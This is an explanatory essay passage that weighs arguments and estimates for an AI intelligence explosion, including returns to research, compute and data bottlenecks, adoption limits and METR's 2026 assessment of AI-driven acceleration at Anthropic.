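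He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

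Thorstad's evidence from computing comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law only because companies increased their research effort by about as much. Thorstad adds that automated researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

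This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. If λ is 1, this means that each time software doubles, the research effort needed to keep it improving at a steady pace must less than double. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the eighteen-fold rise in research effort amounts to only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of transistors, so on this simple reckoning r was about 5 for the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find.

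Chip-making is a poor guide to AI software, since an AI system cannot build a factory by thinking, and the figures for drugs and crops look far worse. But the calculation shows that "ideas get harder to find" does not by itself imply "self-improvement will slow down". *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, if the amount of work done grows fast enough.

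*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that standard models of economic growth generally produce an explosion once people can turn output into more labour, as they could by building more AI workers. A commenter raised this with Riley Harris, who had summarised Thorstad's article on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another commenter replied that the article offers diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, not a decisive one, and asks defenders of the hypothesis for a strong argument on the other side. That is a fair reading, and it makes the objection much weaker than it first sounds.

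Thorstad's point about computing power rests on work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad also notes that the best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

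But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Researchers rate chess programs in Elo points, and as Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A program that gains Elo points at a steady rate is exponentially improving its odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same chess progress can therefore be described as linear or exponential, and the chess results don't show which description is right for intelligence.

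Thorstad argues more convincingly that the growth must be sustained. He cites a 1960 model that fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion. Defenders of an explosion therefore have to show that r would stay above 1 through many rounds of improvement, which a high value today does not show.

His conclusion is stronger than his arguments support. He writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but he also says that his five reasons do not make an explosion physically impossible and only place the burden of proof on its defenders. Someone could accept all five and still reasonably give a sustained explosion a 5% or 10% chance. For an event this important, a 10% chance is too high to call the hypothesis uncontroversially false.

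### A weaker hypothesis

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, answer this kind of criticism in *Rebooting the Singularity* by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version, roughly the one Thorstad attacks, makes very demanding assumptions about growth. The weak version requires only a period of rapid progress after AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

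The growth model supports them on this. Suppose that handing research over to AI cuts the first doubling from six months to one. If r is 0.8, each later doubling takes longer than the one before, so there is no explosion in the technical sense. But ten doublings would still take only about 25 months, ten months less than in the accelerating example above, which began with a six-month doubling. Ord gives a simpler case, in which AI makes research ten times faster and the speed then stays constant. The world would get a decade of progress every year.

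The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly holds that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do, within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Defending this weaker claim does not support Vinge's "blink of an eye" or Kurzweil's universe full of intelligence, since both need far more than a few years of fast progress.

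Kirk-Giannini and Davidson still consider the strong version plausible, citing the speed of recent progress in machine learning as evidence, and they build their own model of when strong growth would occur. The model includes a number, γ (gamma), for how fast the effective supply of AI researchers grows as software improves. They set γ to 1 by default, so doubling efficiency doubles the effective supply of researchers, as in the simpler equation above.

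One reader of the paper objected that copies of a single AI would share the same blind spots, whereas newly hired people bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company able to duplicate Ava, an imaginary star researcher, would get people as good as she is, who could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that kept hiring would have to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted that a couple of extra Avas would help in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns from further copying.

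The value of γ could determine whether growth accelerates. With γ added to the simpler equation, growth accelerates only if γ times r is above 1. If the copies were different enough for γ to be 1, an r of 1.25 would be sufficient, but if γ were 0.7, r would have to be above about 1.43. Nobody can measure γ directly until AI systems do most of the research.

### What the estimates of r are worth

Every estimate of r is difficult to apply to automated research because it relies on data from years when people did nearly all the work. Researchers compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, both on a logarithmic scale, and assume that automated researchers would get similar returns.

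In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared rates of improvement in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in research effort, which they measured by the number of human researchers in the field. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. They also reported that experts "disagree wildly" about how much automated research would speed up progress.

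Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects these estimates and adds his own. His table also includes a later Forethought estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and an earlier one by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
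| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the falling cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which is evidence for an explosion. The range for language models, the technology closest to the one in question, is entirely above 1. But in the other four rows that give a central value, the range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

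In the worked example, Davidson and Houlden's upper value of 3.6 would produce ten doublings in about 15 months, while their lower value of 0.4 would take roughly nine thousand years to produce the same number. A forecaster who is certain that an explosion would follow full automation, or certain that it wouldn't, is claiming to know r much more precisely than anyone has measured it.

The estimates may also overstate how much progress would come from adding researchers without adding chips. AI companies were buying far more chips while they were hiring, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra experiments those chips allowed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that besides sufficient returns, an explosion requires that thinking can largely replace computing power in research.

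*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the same ratio of λ to β and calls the evidence on it inconclusive. It also cites surveys by Grace and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Answers to similar questions have stayed fairly stable over time.

### More researchers or better ones?

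Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, objects that the usual model treats researchers as interchangeable. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and has the same doubt about large numbers of mediocre AI systems.

He therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, companies have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

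To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, and records of how long people take to do METR's test tasks. He calculates that each time the horizon doubles, AI can do about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. That gives a return of 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). For efficiency, he again uses a logarithmic scale, dividing growth of about 2.5 times a year by growth in laboratory staff of about 2.4 times a year to get the 1.07 in the table.

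He then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence, which is noisy. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need and most of the effect of superhuman judgement about which research to pursue. That effect is important in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025.

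The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli pooled four measurements, and the fastest rate is about thirteen times the slowest. Dividing the fastest by his figure for staff growth gives an r of about 1.4, while the slowest gives about 0.1. The slowest rate leaves out improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If the stock of chips is fixed, the lower r may be closer to the truth than it seems.

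### How strong is the loop now?

An estimate of r applies to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop can already sustain itself while people do much of the work. They multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

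They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Raising the index by one point takes roughly 15% more software efficiency, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They calculate the actual gain from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and get about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is about 60% of what the loop needs.

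Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Engineers' reports of their own productivity are weak evidence, and the companies publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending between staff and computing power. The 9% also appears to be rising, and METR's later study of Anthropic attributes most of a recent acceleration there to AI. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself today could become self-sustaining as AI takes over more of the work, so the result is compatible with an r above 1.

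Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, is more sceptical. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where the loop sustains itself at 1, his estimate puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for Cunningham and colleagues. He cites diminishing returns and OpenAI's records, in which its models finish research tasks without help much less often than benchmarks suggest.

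Naam's range looks too narrow, given that measurements of software efficiency alone differ by more than a factor of ten. But he acknowledges that better data are needed, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that he "could well be next". He also expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has, so he disagrees with believers in an explosion about whether that improvement will accelerate.

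The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) compare AI progress with spending on research. They find that progress has accelerated, but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude from their economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

How much less likely acceleration becomes depends on how quickly the required research effort rises. In the worked example, keeping progress steady takes about 74% more effort for each doubling of software if r is 1.25, and about 138% more if r is 0.8. The dividing line between acceleration and slowdown is a 100% increase. Spending is an imperfect measure of effort, because companies competing for the same engineers and chips can bid up wages and chip prices even when ideas aren't getting harder to find.

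## What do predictions of a sudden explosion leave out?

The growth equation in the previous section uses one number for the quality of AI software and another for research effort. But AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, and research needs chips, data and time as well as researchers. People who predict a sudden explosion often leave out both facts. Some also assume that a very capable AI would change the world as soon as it existed, or treat one detailed story about the future as the likely one.

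### Intelligence as a single scale

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, wrote a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", rejecting the popular picture of AI climbing a line that runs from mice through chimpanzees and ordinary people to Einstein, and then passing them all. In passages quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said that octopuses and people are each good at being what they are, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He also argued that because people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, something other than brainpower must limit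 what they can do.

The theorem is the weakest part of this argument. As MIRI points out, "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns, where a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. The actual world has patterns, and some methods can find more kinds of them than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only a coin with that bias, while a rule that counts past tosses can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also notice when heads and tails alternate. Human intelligence is general in this limited sense, which is why people could walk on the Moon although evolution had not prepared them for it.

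MIRI responds to the point about high IQs by arguing that human brains are all very similar, so the cleverest person is no better a guide to what is possible than the cleverest chimpanzee would have been. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned in three days to play the board game Go far better than any person, without studying human games. That is good evidence that a machine can sometimes do without centuries of human culture. But Go, unlike most work, has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could practise against itself and every game showed how well it had played.

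Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar objection to the single scale in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable along one dimension. They would rather discuss power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge.

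The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers with a joke about size. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide could count as larger or smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger. This is a fair reply about an AI that is far ahead of people in every respect, but it helps less with one that is ahead in some respects and behind in others.

Chollet has since made a different objection, that intelligence has a ceiling. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet says that increasing intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, because at some point the ball is almost perfectly round. This counts against an explosion only if people are already close to the ceiling, which the comparison does not show. Even then, machines could be faster and more numerous than people.

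Current models are uneven. Reed (2026) remarks in *The Goodhart Singularity* that few people in 2016 would have predicted a system that could beat law graduates in the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He thinks models become good at whatever they practise. As evidence he cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, where an engineer may spend a week correcting a single weakness in a leading model. Such narrow work would be odd if one general ability determined how well a model did at every task.

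People who predict an explosion can accept all of this, because Good's argument only requires machines to be better than people at designing machines, not at everything. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defines its threshold by research progress rather than intelligence. An AI company reaches the threshold when its AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought expects those systems to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the researchers, but worse at learning from a few examples and at coping with unfamiliar situations.

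I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the prediction narrower.

An AI that is superhuman at AI research could still be mediocre at medicine or at running a company. Reed accepts that AI may automate its own research, but he doubts that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. Anyone who defends an explosion limited to AI research needs a further argument to conclude that general superintelligence would follow, and that argument depends largely on data.

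### Research as thinking alone

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on thinking and programming and 20 on waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the thinking and programming instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it is only five times faster. Amdahl's law gives the general result:

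speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it makes that share.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Whole project if that share is 10 times faster | Whole project if that share is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 95% | 6.9 times faster | 20 times faster |
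| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |

The law treats p as fixed, but p can rise as AI learns to do more. If people start with 20% of the work and their share falls by 60% with each doubling of METR's time horizon, as Tadepalli estimates, they do 8% after one doubling and about 3% after two. That raises the limit from 5 to 12.5 and then to about 31. But this helps only with work that people do, since AI's ability to handle longer tasks does not make an experiment finish sooner.

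Researchers who are short of chips can also change how they work. MIRI imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have the same computers. It guesses that progress might be fifty times faster, partly because they would choose smaller and quicker experiments. By Amdahl's formula, that guess implies faster thinking would speed up about 98% of the work, but MIRI has no measurement to support such a high share.

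*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage eventually stops extra labour from helping.

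For example, suppose a company gets a hundred times as much research labour but no more chips, and labour and chips start with equal weight in its research. If σ is 2, its effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, its effort almost doubles, and more labour could never take it past double. Even a high r (the returns to research) would then not produce an explosion, because research effort could not keep growing. Software would accelerate indefinitely only if new ideas became easier to find as it improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

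They inferred σ from how companies responded to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by using 2% more computing per employee, σ is 2. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

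The two results differ because computing became much cheaper while models became much larger. Companies used far more computing per employee as computing's price fell, which looks like substituting computing for employees. But the price of an experiment close to the size of the largest models rose faster than wages. Companies kept devoting more of their budgets to such experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

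Both estimates are uncertain. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when they calculate the price of computing differently, though they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

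Even so, a σ just below 1 may not matter much in practice. With the equal weights used above, a σ of 0.89 would still let extra labour raise research effort roughly 300-fold before the shortage of chips stopped further gains. That could produce a very large burst of progress, though not an endless explosion.

Their model also shows how smaller experiments could help. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. This is a one-time gain, though. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments. AI could also choose experiments better. A researcher with good judgement may learn as much from ten experiments as another does from a hundred. There is very little evidence on how much AI research speeds up with better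 judgement, or on how soon AI will have it.

Small experiments are least useful for finding improvements that work only in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such improvements may account for much of the measured gain in software efficiency. Forethought, which is generally sympathetic to the idea of an explosion, concedes that this could "very plausibly" block one. If software improved only half as fast without bigger training runs, r would halve, and even the highest central estimate in the previous section would fall from 1.89 to just below 1.

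### The dispute over data

In 2026 much of the argument moved from chips to data. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data, and that it is unclear whether they have become much better at learning from each example. Epoch AI also thinks better data might account for most software progress. If so, past improvement is a poor guide to what AI could achieve by working on algorithms alone.

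Reed argues that AI cannot become good at most things without practice, and that AI companies do not have the data for it to practise on. Programming is an exception, because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs the internet has descriptions and advice, and Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reducing the data an AI needs by a factor of a thousand would not help it learn a job for which there is no data.

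He also doubts that AI could simulate the missing experience. It would have to judge its own progress using tests, and might become good at the tests instead of the job. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. In business, some of the necessary information does not exist until customers choose what to buy. He concludes that superintelligence outside programming and similar fields will be delayed while companies put AI to work in the real economy.

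Forethought answers that automated researchers would invent a better way of learning. A learning method can transfer well from one task to another, even though a trained model transfers badly. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, used the same method to master chess and Go. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was made for text but also works for images and sound. Human learning shows how much room for improvement there is. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. That is a tiny fraction of the practice that Waymo's cars needed.

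Reed replies that researchers cannot tell which learning method is best without a wide range of real problems to test them on. Forethought says that AI companies will have some real tasks to use. How many they would need is unknown, and depending on the number, the delay could be months or years.

The data problem is smaller for AI research, because the companies do that work in-house and can study every mistake. Forethought still expects two things to slow the research. Once AI is better than the best human researchers, it has no experts left to copy. And when it invents a new technique, it has no textbooks or millions of lines of code to learn it from. Forethought thinks these problems would lengthen every round of improvement by about the same proportion, so progress would start more slowly but still accelerate.

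That depends on the handicap staying the same. Suppose three rounds would otherwise take 12, 9 and 7 months. If each takes 1.5 times as long, they last 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, and progress still accelerates. If the handicap grows, so that they take 1.5, 2 and 3 times as long, they last 18, 18 and 21 months, and progress no longer accelerates. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, but nobody has measured it.

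The two sides come closer to agreeing about what happens before AI can take over research. Forethought finds it plausible that a lack of data will delay that step, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little record of how good researchers decide what to try. Transformer quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, as saying that the work depends on scarce human experts. He has a commercial interest in that being true, but he also sees the problem firsthand. Reed expects such difficulties to stretch a takeoff over several more years.

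### Capability and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about what happens after someone builds a capable AI. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. They expect adoption to take decades, however fast invention goes. By calling AI "normal", they mean that it resembles electricity or the internet, not that it is unimportant.

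Their best example is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from electricity only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Safety slows adoption further. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to refine them on real roads and could expand that driving only as fast as was safe. Even where mistakes do less harm, many people use AI only a little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for between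 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, although the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to organise it. Anyone can start using a chatbot at once because it takes instructions in ordinary language. The group also argues that an intelligence explosion depends on very few users, namely the AI companies, which adopt their own models immediately. Slow adoption by hospitals doesn't delay them.

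That is a good answer about the explosion itself. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less grant it, since they say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. It is less convincing about the effects on everyone else. A doctor who types questions into a chatbot may be like an early factory owner who had electric power but had not yet reorganised anything around it. The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent AI could overcome such obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. But even with less red tape, hospitals and factories would still have to change how they work.

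If Reed is right, slow adoption would hold back capability too, because AI would need data from real workplaces to become good at most jobs.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind AI 2027. They used "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. All five agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. For example, automating part of AI research would speed up the research overall only moderately, because something else would become the bottleneck. They also agreed that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

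They thought AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They did not expect strong AGI before 2029, or AI that was discovering new science independently by early that year. The second forecast already looks too cautious, because by mid-2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Whether it holds now depends on how much human guidance "independently" allows.

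They disagree mainly about where strong AGI would come from. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no laboratory can develop strong AGI without feedback from the outside world, which takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

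### Trends and stories

Forecasters often get their dates by extending a trend, and some treat the trend as a law. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. It doubled about seven and a half times in roughly two years, reaching about twelve hours. If it rises as fast for another two years, it will reach about a year of full-time work. If it doubles half as often, it will reach about four weeks. Both projections fit the past data, and choosing between them requires a view about what caused the trend and whether those causes will last.

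There is still a good case for taking trends seriously. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power and investment among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value. Critics who point to one scarce resource also tend to underestimate how well people work around shortages. According to Forethought, the limited supply of good text on the internet held AI back in 2025, but companies kept up the overall pace with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But somebody had to develop that alternative, and a forecaster who extends the trend assumes that somebody will develop another each time a resource runs short.

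Every detail added to a story makes it more vivid and can make it feel more believable, but it also makes the story less probable, because one more thing has to happen. The following scenario and its probabilities are invented.

| Event | Chance, if everything above it happens | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research by 2032 | 40% | 40% |
| Progress then accelerates | 50% | 20% |
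| One company has a clear lead | 60% | 12% |
| That company is American | 80% | 9.6% |
| A foreign government steals its best model | 30% | 2.9% |
| The US government takes over the company | 25% | 0.7% |

None of the chances in the middle column is tiny, yet the complete story has less than a 1% chance of coming true. A reader who concludes that the story will probably happen because it is gripping has made a serious mistake.

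But the low figure is almost no evidence against an explosion. In this example, the general claim that AI takes over research by 2032 and progress then accelerates has a 20% chance. It would still be true if two companies were level or if nobody stole anything, so a critic who shows that the theft is far-fetched weakens the story without lowering the 20%.

AI 2027 presents a detailed scenario of this kind, but not as the most likely course of events. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who helped write it, gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, for strong AGI. They thought it could plausibly arrive in 2027 but expected it later. The scenario also had the US Defense Department signing large contracts with AI companies in late 2026, but the department did so in the summer of 2025. That error doesn't tell us whether automated research would accelerate.

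Critics can misuse the same arithmetic. Someone could divide the path to an explosion into five steps, give each a 50% chance, and conclude that the chance of an explosion is about 3%. This is correct only if each step has a 50% chance once all the earlier ones have happened. If success at the first two steps would make each of the other three 90% likely, the result is about 18%. The chance of an explosion is higher still if other paths to it skip some of the steps.

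## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year or two earlier, and AI was probably the main reason. METR reached this conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which is the most detailed measurement so far of AI's effect on AI research and development (R&D). Other evidence from 2026 is more mixed, and even a doubled rate does not show whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

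### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. They saw scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), did not ask to try the models themselves.

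The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement also draws on the interviews and on non-public evidence. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

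METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that the staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The 80% is a share of the increase in the rate of progress, not of all progress. If the rate went from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore be making the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, that figure would be about 1.2 if the rate actually rose to 1.3, and about 2.1 if it rose to 3.

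### What could make the estimate wrong

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the 1.9 figure. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. These gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The assumptions matter because benchmark results can show that a new model solves more tasks than an old one, but the gap between their index scores depends on how much harder the extra tasks are.

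When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the measured acceleration probably never happened.

A slow baseline would have a similar effect. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually low. If the company was progressing at 80% of its normal pace during that period, a rate 1.9 times the baseline is about 1.5 times normal.

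The index also consists largely of tasks that a computer or a marker can easily check. Companies can train models on such tasks by trial and error, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do open-ended work. But METR thinks its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and AECI has at times understated how much more useful models were becoming in practice.

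METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training computation, experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is still some evidence against the view that extra research labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips, but it does not refute that view. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, which leaves open how much more computation Anthropic was using for experiments.

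Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR writes that even the evidence it saw often had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic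 would publish its own analysis.

His second reason is plausible, but it would apply whether the hidden evidence was strong or weak, so outsiders can't infer its strength from the redactions. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

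The public version of that report had put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

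Outside commentators mostly accepted the doubling and complained about the secrecy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), found the result unsurprising and suggested that Congress should ask to see the full report. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed to the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can try. Brinsa complained that if a model helps to build its successor, the delay before outsiders hear of it uses up the time in which anyone could intervene.

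### From faster workers to a faster laboratory

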